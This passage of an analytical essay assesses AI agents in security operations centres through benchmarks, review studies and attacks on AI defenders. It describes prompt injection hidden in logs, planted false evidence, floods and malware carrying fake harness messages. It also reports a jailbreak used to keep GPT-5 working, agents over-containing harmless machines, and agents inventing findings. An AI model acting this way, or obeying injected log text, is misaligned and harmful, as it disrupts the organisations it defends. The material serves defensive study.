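AIDA is designed to address these failures. A model called the Strategist chooses the searches, and ordinary software runs them and records every result, including the empty ones. The Strategist must then commit to a verdict. A second model, the Adversary, checks the verdict and the evidence for contradictions or gaps without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. A third, the Judge, decides or asks for another round of searches. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs either evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently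 complete search, which is a stricter standard than the common designs use.

In one case, a user logged in to her email seven times in three minutes. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack, because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The Adversary pointed out that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that email programs often reconnect like this. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

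AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attacks, a recall of 96.9%. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest of the common designs cost under 2 cents. In the imaginary SOC, AIDA would cost about $1,100 a day. If its error rates stayed the same there, it would catch 19 of the 20 attacks and make about 117 false escalations, a precision of around 14%.

That is a large improvement on the other designs, but a far simpler system would have beaten AIDA on this test. Two Wazuh rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would score an F1 of about 0.99. Nobody could have known to choose those rules without seeing the answers, and the method would work badly on a network where ordinary visitors trigger the same errors. Still, it shows how repetitive the attacks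 in the test are. Scanning for services and gaining administrator rights produced only five attack alerts, and AIDA caught one of them. Five alerts are too few to prove much, but a SOC particularly needs to catch an intruder with administrator rights.

AIDA's written instructions may also have helped a great deal. The Strategist's instructions state that wrongly dismissing an alert is the worse mistake, and that in scanning attacks the alert itself may be the only evidence, so an empty search doesn't mean the alert is harmless. Nearly all the attacks in this test involve scanning. Tsegai and colleagues refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. They gave all six designs the same model and tools, but they don't list these instructions among the things the designs shared. Part of AIDA's lead could therefore come from instructions that any of the other agents could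 have followed.

A second scenario from the same dataset is somewhat reassuring. It has different attacks, including password cracking and data theft, and only 20 of its 337 alerts are attacks. AIDA, with its instructions unchanged, caught 19 of the 20 and made two false escalations. But the test is small, and the logs come from the same family of simulated networks.

### Does it help to divide the work?

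CORTEX, described earlier, also splits the job among separate agents that classify the alert, gather evidence and reach a verdict. Wei and colleagues report that it produced fewer false positives and better investigations than single agents. Their alerts came from working SOCs, an advantage over ALERT-BENCH. But CORTEX also has prepared workflows and fixed tests, which could help a single agent too, so the division of work may not be the only cause of the improvement.

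Tsegai and colleagues tried to separate the effects by removing parts of AIDA, using 300 alerts of which 54 were attacks. The Strategist alone had an F1 of 0.917. Adding the Judge raised it to 0.946. All three roles together reached 0.952 but used more than five times as many tokens as the Strategist alone. When the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge, F1 fell to 0.895, the only change whose effect they could distinguish from chance.

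Most of AIDA's advantage therefore seems to come from a single well-instructed agent, and the extra agents mainly reduce false alarms. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's decisions, all of them mistaken escalations of harmless alerts. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had dismissed.

The ALERT-BENCH results also give a rough idea of the tradeoff in CORTEX's rule that one workflow's verdict is enough to escalate. If a SOC ran all five common designs and escalated whatever any of them escalated, it would catch 199 of the 225 attacks, compared with 134 for the best design alone, but it would make 143 false escalations instead of one. Its F1 would be about 0.70, lower than the best design's. A SOC that strongly prioritises catching attacks might still prefer this rule.

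### Benchmarks for investigation and reading

ALERT-BENCH and the triage part of SIABench include harmless alerts, so they can measure false escalations. Other benchmarks for SOC work start from real attacks or malware and test how well a model can investigate them.

For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company that uses Microsoft's cloud, and collected its logs in 57 tables. They mapped which alerts shared an account, address or device, then used a language model to turn paths through this map into questions. The test uses 589 of these questions. A typical question describes one alert and asks for something, such as the identifier of a compromised account, that the agent can find only by tracing the connections to another alert. The agent has to work out for itself how the tables are organised.

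A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains an earlier step in the trail, with 0.4 points for the step just before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. GPT-4o marks the answers, and Wu and colleagues checked its judgements by hand. Because the average includes partial credit, an agent that averages 0.6 may have answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly.

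SC Media reported a top score of 56.2% in 2025, for GPT-5 in its high reasoning mode. The best score in the latest version of the paper is 60.6%, for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1, the model behind the main ALERT-BENCH results, scored 33.8%, so newer models might miss fewer attacks on ALERT-BENCH than the five common designs did.

Some other high scores on ExCyTIn-Bench depend on help that a SOC couldn't provide. When Microsoft (2025) announced the benchmark, it gave 56.3% as the score for the best prompting techniques. Wu and colleagues reached that score with the older GPT-4o by giving the agent up to three attempts at each question. The agent could retry after a wrong answer only because the software had the answer key. Limited to one attempt, GPT-4o scored 39.0% using the best technique.

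The other part of SIABench has 229 questions about 25 incidents from websites that train junior analysts. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the questions to remove hints. For example, they asked whether there was any sign of a port scan instead of which address carried it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident correctly, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. Many mistakes followed from earlier ones. If the agent failed to extract a malicious file, it also got the later questions about that file wrong. The number of incidents with no wrong answers may be more relevant than the average, because missing one compromised machine in a real investigation can let the intruder back in.

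*CyberSOCEval* (2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests how well models understand two kinds of document. One is a record of what a piece of malware did in a sealed test environment, and the other is a report on attackers' methods. The model answers multiple-choice questions that can have several correct options. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains the two ways of marking the answers. Exact match gives credit only if the model picks every correct option and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of correct choices by the number of options that are either correct or chosen. A model that picks three of four correct options and no wrong ones gets zero by the first method and 0.75 by the second. According to Cyber Security News, models scored about 15% to 28% on the malware records and 43% to 53% on the reports when the benchmark was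 released.

| Benchmark | Task | Marking | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | Search a SIEM, then escalate or dismiss an alert | Match with a hidden label | F1 of 0.744 for common designs and 0.958 for AIDA (2026) |
| SIABench, triage | Judge an alert from recorded traffic | Match with a label | 98% on 100 alerts and 97% on 35 (GPT-5, 2026) |
| SIABench, incidents | Answer 229 questions about 25 incidents | Match with published solutions | 8 of 25 incidents fully solved (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026) |
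| ExCyTIn-Bench | Answer 589 questions by searching 57 log tables | Full or partial credit, judged by GPT-4o | 0.562 (GPT-5, 2025), then 0.606 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| CyberSOCEval | Answer multiple-choice questions about malware and attackers | All correct options and no others | About 28% on malware and 53% on threat intelligence (2025) |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks. A model could do badly on CyberSOCEval's malware questions and still be good at recognising that a clerk's odd login came from a VPN.

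SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* argues more broadly that none of the benchmarks it examined measure what matters to defenders. SentinelLABS belongs to a security vendor, but its main point is fair, because the tests cover narrow tasks while SOC work is continuous, shared among colleagues and often interrupted. The paper also objects that all of these benchmarks use language models to mark other language models, often from the same vendor. That objection applies to ExCyTIn-Bench, where GPT-4o marks answers from OpenAI's other models as well as its competitors', but not to ALERT-BENCH, which simply compares each answer with a label.

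### What the tests leave out

SIABench assumes that all the evidence is intact and accessible. In practice, intruders delete logs, sensors fail and some machines never had a sensor. ExCyTIn-Bench gives some idea of how much missing evidence could matter. When Wu and colleagues removed the tables of alerts, as if the detection rules had missed the attack, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. The score fell to 0.184 when the model also had to search 44 days of logs instead of only the period of the attack.

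Agents in these tests also have little of the organisational knowledge that Shoard values in human analysts. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving them information about account roles and planned maintenance, along with change records. Without such context, some alerts may be impossible to judge. AIDA missed three of the attack alerts Tsegai and colleagues used, which differed from harmless log entries only in the time and a process number.

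The labels used to score agents can be wrong too. ALERT-BENCH counts an alert as harmless if it matches nothing in the record of the attack, which is reasonable on a simulated network where the researchers know what the attackers did. A working SOC has only its analysts' past verdicts to use as labels. Suppose the analysts in the imaginary SOC mistakenly closed 10 of the 20 real attacks. An agent that repeated all their verdicts would get a perfect score, while one that caught all 20 attacks would be marked down for 10 false escalations.

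Agents can also give different answers to the same question. Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. The scores varied fairly little overall, but GPT-4o's varied more on the harder tasks. The models didn't always use the same commands, and a single wrong command could change the final result. Tsegai and colleagues ran each design once per alert, so their results don't show how often an agent's verdict would change between runs. That affects whether a SOC could reduce misses by running an agent twice. If an agent misses a random 5% of attacks on each run, escalating an alert if either run flags it would cut misses to about 0.25%, but a second run wouldn't help if the agent misses the same attacks every time.

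GPT-5's SIABench scores may overstate how many investigations it would finish in a SOC. It stopped on some tasks because they appeared to break OpenAI's usage policies. Jajodia and colleagues got it to continue by using a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions, but a SOC could hardly rely on that during an attack.

Attacks are also much more common in these tests than in the imaginary SOC. They make up 18% of alerts in ALERT-BENCH's main sample and 6% in its second scenario, compared with 0.2% in the imaginary SOC. The scores above are all for agents working alone, rather than with working analysts, on logs that contain no evidence planted to deceive them.

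### What developers claim for their own systems

Some published claims rest on much less evidence than the benchmarks provide. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a test of a prototype triage agent on six made-up alerts. The agent had perfect precision and recall, while a set of fixed rules had a recall of 0.75, which means the rules missed one of four attacks. That one alert is too little evidence for the survey's conclusion that such agents can reduce missed detections without losing precision.

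Simbian, a company that sells a SOC agent, published a leaderboard in June 2025 on which language models completed 61% to 67% of the investigation tasks. *Measuring LLM Performance in the SOC* quotes Simbian's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, as saying that the company's own agent made the benchmark possible. The leaderboard may help someone choose a model to run inside that agent, but it can't show whether the agent is better than a competitor's. Completing an investigation task also isn't the same as judging an alert correctly.

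In a statement quoted by SecurityBrief, Simbian also claimed 95% accuracy for its work in customers' SOCs. The statement doesn't define accuracy or mention an outside check. If accuracy means the share of alerts judged correctly, the script that closes everything would score higher in the imaginary SOC. Recall of 95% would be impressive, provided that precision was reasonable too.

| System | Claim | What the figure measures | Who checked it |
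|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 96.9% recall, 94.8% precision | Verdicts on 1,247 replayed alerts | Its developers, using another group's dataset and labelling method |
| CORTEX | Fewer false positives than single agents | Verdicts on alerts from working SOCs | Its developers |
| Survey prototype | 100% recall and precision | Verdicts on six made-up alerts | Its developers |
| Simbian's leaderboard | 61–67% | Investigation tasks completed by models | Simbian |
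| Simbian's product | 95% accuracy | Undefined in the company's statement | No outside checker named |

A customer would find it hard to verify a claim about recall. Analysts see every false escalation, so these are easy to count, but counting missed attacks requires someone to investigate the alerts that the agent closed. In the imaginary SOC, the agent closes about 9,780 alerts a day, and one of them is a real attack. An analyst who rechecked 500 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding the attack. At 13 minutes per alert, the work would take more than 100 hours.

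## Whether people working with AI catch its mistakes

At Level 2 of the autonomy ladder, an analyst's approval is meant to stop the agent from locking the payroll clerk's account by mistake. Trials in which analysts do better work with AI than without it mostly don't show whether analysts catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an agent judges 97 alerts in 100 correctly, and an analyst who would have got 80 right by herself approves everything it suggests. Her accuracy rises to 97% even though she catches none of the agent's mistakes.

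### Speed and accuracy with an agent's help

The clearest evidence that AI helps comes from *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a randomised trial by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In the trial, 148 people with varying experience of SOC work investigated two simulated alerts. One concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other a run of failed Microsoft logins that suggested someone was trying out stolen passwords. The researchers assigned each person either to use Dropzone AI's agent or to work by hand with Amazon's and Microsoft's security tools. They scored the answers against model investigations written by experts.

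People with the agent finished much sooner. They were also more accurate, but it is harder to establish by how much because the published figures conflict. The table compares the figures in Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* with those in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

| Measure | Cloud storage alert, by hand → with agent | Failed logins alert, by hand → with agent |
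|---|---|---|
| Average time | 105 → 58 minutes | 78 → 30 minutes |
| Accuracy, according to Dropzone AI | 68% → 97% | 63% → 85% |
| Accuracy, according to Virtualization Review | 86% → 97% | 81% → 85% |

The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement (2025) gives accuracy gains of 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second. Dropzone AI's figures work out to gains of 29 percentage points for the first and 22 for the second. Virtualization Review's figures work out to only 11 and 4 points, and a 4-point gap between two groups of about 74 people could easily be chance. The group with the agent was more accurate in all three versions, so that finding is probably right.

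Dropzone AI says it commissioned the trial. The Cloud Security Alliance says the company is a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on its content. Random assignment and a fixed marking scheme offer some protection against bias, but they don't affect the choice of tasks. Both alerts had already been escalated, and participants had to validate a malicious finding. The trial therefore can't show how the agent affects an analyst working through hundreds of false alarms.

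The alliance also presents the results as evidence that AI protects analysts from fatigue. Between the first alert and the second, the completeness of investigations fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the AI group. But the two alerts were different problems, so the agent may just have been more useful on the second.

The trial also doesn't settle whether people relied on the agent too much. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. If Dropzone AI's accuracy figures are right, one group was correct about two-thirds of the time and the other nearly always, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy in either group. That would weaken Virtualization Review's interpretation of the ratings as a sign that the agent didn't create false assurance. A better test, which the announcement doesn't mention, would give some participants a wrong report from the agent and count how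 many rejected it.

Microsoft ran earlier randomised trials of its Security Copilot assistant, and in 2024 it published a study linking the assistant to quicker handling of incidents in live operations. Live operations are more realistic than simulated alerts, but a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence that the assistant caused the improvement. A SOC that adopts an assistant in March may also have hired two senior analysts that month. Or it may have bought the assistant because February was unusually bad, in which case April would probably have been better anyway. Random assignment deals with both problems because such differences should affect the two groups about equally.

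Familiarity with the tickets confounded the comparison Banstola and colleagues made in their eight-ticket test at the university SOC. Counting only the first attempt at each ticket removes that effect. First attempts averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, which is 37% less, but the two averages come from different sets of four tickets. The two people who worked the tickets had also built the agent. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, not a vendor, funded the project.

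The same group then gave the agent, which they call the Companion, to the SOC's other analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) covers 108 real tickets between late April and July 2026. The three analysts who used the Companion most had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket. Before the trial, the fastest had estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand, and the second had estimated 10 to 20. The slowest had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it isn't clear that the agent saved that person any time. The researchers put the overall saving at 30% to 50%, but this depends heavily on the analysts' memories and impressions.

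Together, these studies make it likely that agents save a lot of time on investigations. Only the randomised trial measured accuracy against an agreed answer.

### What analysts ask when they have the choice

Analysts with a chat assistant seem to make the final judgement themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, which is only about seven per analyst per month. A minority of the analysts accounted for most of the sustained use. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, 31% of the queries were about understanding commands and 22% about writing or editing text. In 41% of cases, the analyst made only one query.

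Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence, and rarely to decide high-stakes questions such as whether an alert was an attack. An analyst might typically paste in a long, garbled command found on a laptop and ask what it does. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, similarly reports that analysts preferred to get evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

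This is somewhat reassuring, but an analyst can make her own decision and still depend on the model. If it explains most of a command but omits the part that downloads a file, she may misunderstand the command and close the alert. The GPT-4 users got a verdict only if they asked for one, whereas an agent's report usually includes one. How analysts treated the chat assistant is therefore weak evidence of how they will treat a finished report.

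### Automation bias

People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to accept its answers without enough checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on whether language models over-rely on their own tools, summarises decades of research on this bias in people. That research distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem that the machine didn't point out.

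In the clerk's case, an analyst makes an error of commission if she approves the lock even though the log in front of her shows that the São Paulo login came through the clerk's usual VPN. She makes an error of omission if the thief has also set the mailbox to forward every message to an outside address and she doesn't check for this because the agent didn't. Errors of omission are harder to prevent by reviewing reports, because nothing in the report is false. Banstola and colleagues cite a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details.

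Asking the agent to explain its answer may not help analysts much in catching its mistakes. Some of the experiments that *Trusting the Tool* cites found that explanations made people rely on AI more, including when they shouldn't have. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. Checking a SOC report can take as much work as the original search, because an analyst may have to search the logs again to confirm that the agent searched the right ones.

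False alarms can cause the opposite problem, in which people start to ignore a machine that is sometimes right. In the previous section's imaginary SOC, about six in seven of AIDA's lock requests would be mistaken. An analyst reviewing them would soon get into the habit of refusing, and might refuse a real one. If 99 requests in 100 were correct, she would get into the habit of approving. A more accurate agent makes fewer mistakes, but the reviewer has less reason to expect each one.

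At Level 3 the analyst only monitors, and she can lose track of what is going on. After watching the agent lock sixty accounts, she has seen only summaries, without the knowledge she would have gained by investigating the logins herself, such as which logs she had searched, what she had ruled out and what still bothered her. If the next lock looks odd, she has to work out what the agent did and whether to override it, which may take most of an investigation, while the clerk is locked out or the thief is still at work.

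For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, above invented facts and leaked data. One SOC manager predicted that people who find a model works at home will start using it in the SOC, and eventually "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always verify the model's output, and blamed time pressure, tiredness, and answers that sound coherent even when wrong.

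People may under-report this to an interviewer, so the true number could be higher. Interviews also can't show how many mistakes get through. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without AI, while the researchers vary the AI's output. That would come much closer to testing human review than the trials above.

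### What happened to 108 drafts

The university SOC's tickets are the best available evidence of how analysts review an agent's work on real alerts. The Companion drafted a report for each ticket, and the analyst decided what to file. Banstola and colleagues compared the drafts with the final reports. Analysts reused at least part of the text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%) and filed it word for word on 35. But they did not approve everything. They kept the Companion's verdict on only 72 tickets and deleted its recommended action on 34.

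The direction of the changes is important, though. The counts in the table come from the paper or follow from its totals.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed "harmless" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts moved 34 verdicts towards harmless and two towards malicious. They left all 38 verdicts of harmless unchanged. These may all have been correct, since most alerts in any SOC are harmless. But if the Companion dismissed a real attack, it was among them, and no analyst caught it. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so we can't know from the study whether this happened.

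Many of the changes drew on local knowledge, as Gartner's Pete Shoard would expect. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as harmless came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. The Companion flagged each one as suspicious, but the analysts knew that students on a university network set up such tunnels all the time. Intruders can use the same service, so closing these tickets will nearly always be right but could still miss a real intrusion.

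Analysts caught two clear mistakes. In one, an alert linked to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the Companion wrote its report as if it had found that malware on the computer. In the other, it named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst noticed only after asking where the address had come from. In the earlier eight-ticket test, the agent called an alert for a database attack malicious and recommended isolating the machine. Banstola and colleagues told it to read the traffic, which turned out to be a request for a picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name.

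In all three cases the agent had raised a false alarm, so the reviewer could find evidence of the mistake in the report or with a single search. Reviewers have less to notice when an agent wrongly dismisses an attack.

Banstola and colleagues say their observations seem to ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. They have some grounds for this, because the analysts were suspicious for a good reason and relaxed when the researchers dealt with it. For the first four weeks, analysts hardly used the Companion because it reported its lookups as text, which a model can make up. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, which the model couldn't have faked because it handled only text. Use rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in those first weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

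However, a screenshot proves only that a lookup happened, not that it was the right one or that the agent did enough of them. The conditions also favoured careful review. Managers gave access only to experienced analysts, partly so that they would spot errors, and analysts used the tool at their own risk because it had no official approval. Even so, they sent the Companion a follow-up question or correction on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The researchers wonder how trust might change once management formally approves such a tool.

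### How long a reviewer has

The university analysts usually spent 7 to 21 minutes on a ticket, including the time the agent took to run. Analysts in a busier SOC may not have that long. The typical ten-person team has about 57 working hours a day between them, or roughly 206,000 seconds. The table divides this time by the number of cases that need a person's approval, first if the team does nothing else and then if it can spare a quarter of its time for approvals.

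| Approvals per day | Time for each, using all staff time | Time for each, using a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 219 (the imaginary SOC's escalations) | 16 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 206 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 3,000 (a reported daily alert count) | 69 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 10,000 (every alert in the imaginary SOC) | 21 seconds | 5 seconds |

In the top row, an analyst has time to open the log and check the main facts, but in 17 seconds she can only read the summary and click. The bottom row shows the workload if a person had to approve every dismissal as well as every escalation, which no team of ten could do properly. Human approval therefore mostly covers the alerts that an agent proposes to act on. Even an analyst who reviewed every escalation perfectly would not see an attack that the agent had dismissed.

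Averages also hide the busiest moments. Suppose an attacker tries a list of stolen passwords at three in the morning, and the agent asks the only analyst on shift to lock 120 accounts within half an hour. She has 15 seconds for each. At three minutes each, she would need six hours. She could sensibly approve all 120 together if the evidence is the same for each, but a single misjudgement would then lock out 120 people.

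If an agent proposes locking out 200 innocent people a day, an analyst who catches 90% of the mistakes still lets 20 people be locked out, and one who catches half lets 100 be locked out. These catch rates are invented, because the studies of SOC analysts above don't supply a real one. A SOC could measure its own by adding a few deliberately wrong reports to the queue each week and counting how many its analysts reject, provided that nobody can act on the ones they approve.

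Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It also gives up most of the time the AI saves, so a SOC would probably do it only for a sample. In the imaginary SOC, 5% of the escalations is 11 cases a day, or about two and a half hours of work at 13 minutes each. Adding a few dismissed alerts to the sample would give analysts some chance of finding those the AI was wrong to dismiss, which they are never asked to approve.

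Several of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed suggested using a second model to check the first. In the tests of AIDA, such a check removed false alarms but never recovered an attack that the first model had dismissed. Most interviewees wanted models to risk false alarms rather than missed attacks, and to leave the final check to people. That is reasonable when missing an attack is the greater danger, but it gives people more alerts to check and less time for each.

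### Where future reviewers will learn

Some practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that only experts can reliably spot errors in a model's output. Shoard expects skills to erode as automation spreads. If the practitioners are right, that would weaken human review too. One analyst compared the likely loss of skill to the decline of map reading, which few people can still do.

The most relevant data come from picoCTF, an annual contest run by Carnegie Mellon University in which students solve security puzzles. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined people who entered in more than one year. Of 800 who returned before AI tools were common, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of 3,824 who returned after 2023. Over the same period, first-time entrants became much better at hard puzzles.

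Returning students may have been letting AI solve the puzzles and learning less, but a percentile can also fall when someone has learned as much as ever. If AI helps newcomers most, returning students will lose ground to them however much they have learned. The later group is also larger and may include more casual entrants. The earlier group returned in 2022, when an expanded beginner track may have made it easier to climb the rankings. Kearns and colleagues think a 43-point gap is too large for changes in the field alone to explain, but they acknowledge that their data can't confirm the cause.

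Their preliminary evidence about unsupervised agents is more directly relevant to review. In 2026, some entrants' agents found made-up flags on outside websites and submitted them without any check. Several entrants then wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification or to ask them to get the sites taken down. They apparently hadn't known where their agents were getting answers. A professional analyst would probably be more careful than these students, who had little to lose and hadn't been taught to supervise an agent.

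Some security staff say AI can also help people learn. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that his company uses a language model to train new staff in an office with high turnover. The model writes exercises for each skill level, and he said new staff now become useful much faster. An engineer elsewhere had given juniors a searchable assistant so they could ask it about unfamiliar systems instead of interrupting senior colleagues. One of the university analysts said the Companion took away the boring procedural work and left more time to study each ticket in depth.

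Okada, Oba and Yanai at Panasonic tried something closer to tutoring in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026). Their system reads a SOC report and comments on it using a checklist drawn from published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. They report that both novices and veterans got more actionable feedback from it than from existing methods. However, they assessed only the comments, not whether the people who received them became better analysts.

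That distinction matters because people are poor judges of how much they have learned from AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who got fluent help from a model felt strongly that they understood, but learned the least. A junior analyst who reads fifty well-written investigations may feel that she could have done them herself. The Panasonic system has an advantage here because an analyst can write a report first and then have the system comment on it.

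The university SOC kept some of this practice by giving the Companion only to analysts who had worked there for at least six months, so beginners still handled tickets by hand. A commercial SOC could do the same, but it would have to keep paying juniors for work that an agent does in a few minutes, and saving on junior work is one of the main reasons to buy an agent.

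## Whether attackers can mislead an AI defender

The agents' mistakes in the previous two sections were accidental. An attacker can also try to cause mistakes, because a SOC agent has to read text that attackers write. When someone fails to sign in to the payroll clerk's account, the login system usually records the user name they typed, and a thief can type anything in that box. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on using traps and AI agents to investigate intruders, lists similar openings in cloud storage, where intruders choose the names of the files they request, the request parameters and the text that identifies their browser. A good log copies all of this exactly, since it may be evidence.

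Traps such as decoy folders increase the exposure because they are meant to alert defenders to anyone who touches them. An intruder who recognises a decoy and can save a file there can therefore expect a defender to read the file.

Attackers forged log entries to hide their activity long before SOCs used language models. Language models add a new risk because they receive instructions and data as text in the same prompt and may mistake one for the other. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this "instruction boundary collapse". *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that malicious text in a log, unlike text on a web page, is part of the evidence the model has to analyse. If a SOC agent skips a suspicious log entry, as an agent booking flights could skip a suspicious web page, it may miss the attack.

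### Orders, false evidence and floods

An attacker can mislead an agent in at least three ways. One is to hide an order in the data, such as a fake message from the SOC manager with instructions to close the alert. This is the simplest form of prompt injection.

Attackers can also plant false evidence, such as text suggesting that the São Paulo login was part of a planned security test. An agent that believes this text can close a real alert while still following its own instructions. A filter that looks for commands will miss the text because it contains none.

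The attacker can also flood the agent with irrelevant material so that it reaches its step limit or never gets to the records that matter. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Luo and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents, not specifically SOC agents, and found 36 unknown flaws in 16 of them that could let an attacker exhaust the agents' resources. Results from ExCyTIn-Bench, which is closer to SOC work, hint at a similar problem. GPT-4o scored lower when it had more logs to search, even though nobody had added them to confuse it. The common agent designs in ALERT-BENCH usually dismissed an attack when their searches found nothing, so a flood might only have to keep the agent from finding the right records.

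Some real malware already carries text aimed at AI analysts. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data. The researchers link the program to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 fake system messages that imitate the format a harness uses to pass material to a model. The messages report an expired session, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures. They seem intended to convince the agent that its session has broken down, so that it abandons the analysis.

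SentinelLABS doesn't report that this worked on anyone's agent. The OECD's incident database entry, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), describes the messages as causing agents to misread or abort their analysis. However, the entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", and the SentinelLABS analysis supports only the attempt. Earlier malware, including a Windows example that the security company Check Point documented in 2025, used a single planted instruction or header. Attackers are therefore trying to deceive AI tools, but experiments are needed to measure how often they succeed.

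### OpenSec: containment with an attacker's text in the evidence

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested whether agents with real authority in a simulated network hold back when some of their evidence comes from the attacker. Each episode is one intrusion in which the attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker, but software restricts it to moves that fit the scenario.

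The defending agent has 15 steps. At each one it can search the logs, fetch an email or alert, isolate a computer, block a web domain, reset a user's account or submit its report. The attack continues meanwhile unless the agent contains it. Every scenario includes planted text. The scoring software measures containment by the agent's actions, regardless of what the agent writes in its report.

The paper covers four models, and *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (Barnes, 2026) extends the test to eight. Each model played 40 episodes. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

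| Model | Episodes in which it contained something | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of the episodes with containment that included a wrong one | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 39 | 98% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 37 | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 38% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 54% |
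| GPT-5.2 Codex | 39 | 24 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 27% |

Barnes reports that every model identified the real threat when it acted. But the models also isolated harmless machines or blocked harmless domains, taking roughly two to eight wrong actions for every ten correct ones. An attacker who can provoke such mistakes has little need to break anything, because the defender takes down its own services, as an AI team did in a live contest described later.

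The paper's false-positive rates of 45–97.5% are the share of episodes in which the agent made at least one wrong containment, even if it also made the right one. Every episode contains a real attack, so the essay is wrong to say that the models acted on episodes "they should have left alone". The figures therefore can't be compared with the 2% of harmless alerts that the agent in the imaginary SOC escalates by mistake.

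Barnes singles out Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its restraint. It waited until about step 11 on average to act, while GPT-5.2 acted at about step 4. But Sonnet 4.5 still made a wrong containment in 18 of the 25 episodes in which it acted, and the attacker stole data in all 15 episodes in which it didn't. Much of its lower error count comes from not responding to real attacks.

It is also unclear how much of this is due to deception. Barnes sorts the planted text into crude orders, text that blends in with normal SOC material (such as a false security advisory or a forged log entry), and complex text that works over several steps or languages. Crude orders influenced the agents' actions 0–7.5% of the time, blended text 15–45% and complex text 0–15%. Blended text influenced GPT-5.2 25% of the time, yet the model made wrong containments in 82.5% of episodes. It tended to isolate the same machine in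 the attack path and to block harmless billing and personnel sites, often without first looking for evidence about them. Barnes attributes this to habits from training. The published results do not include a comparison with episodes without planted text, which would have separated habit from deception.

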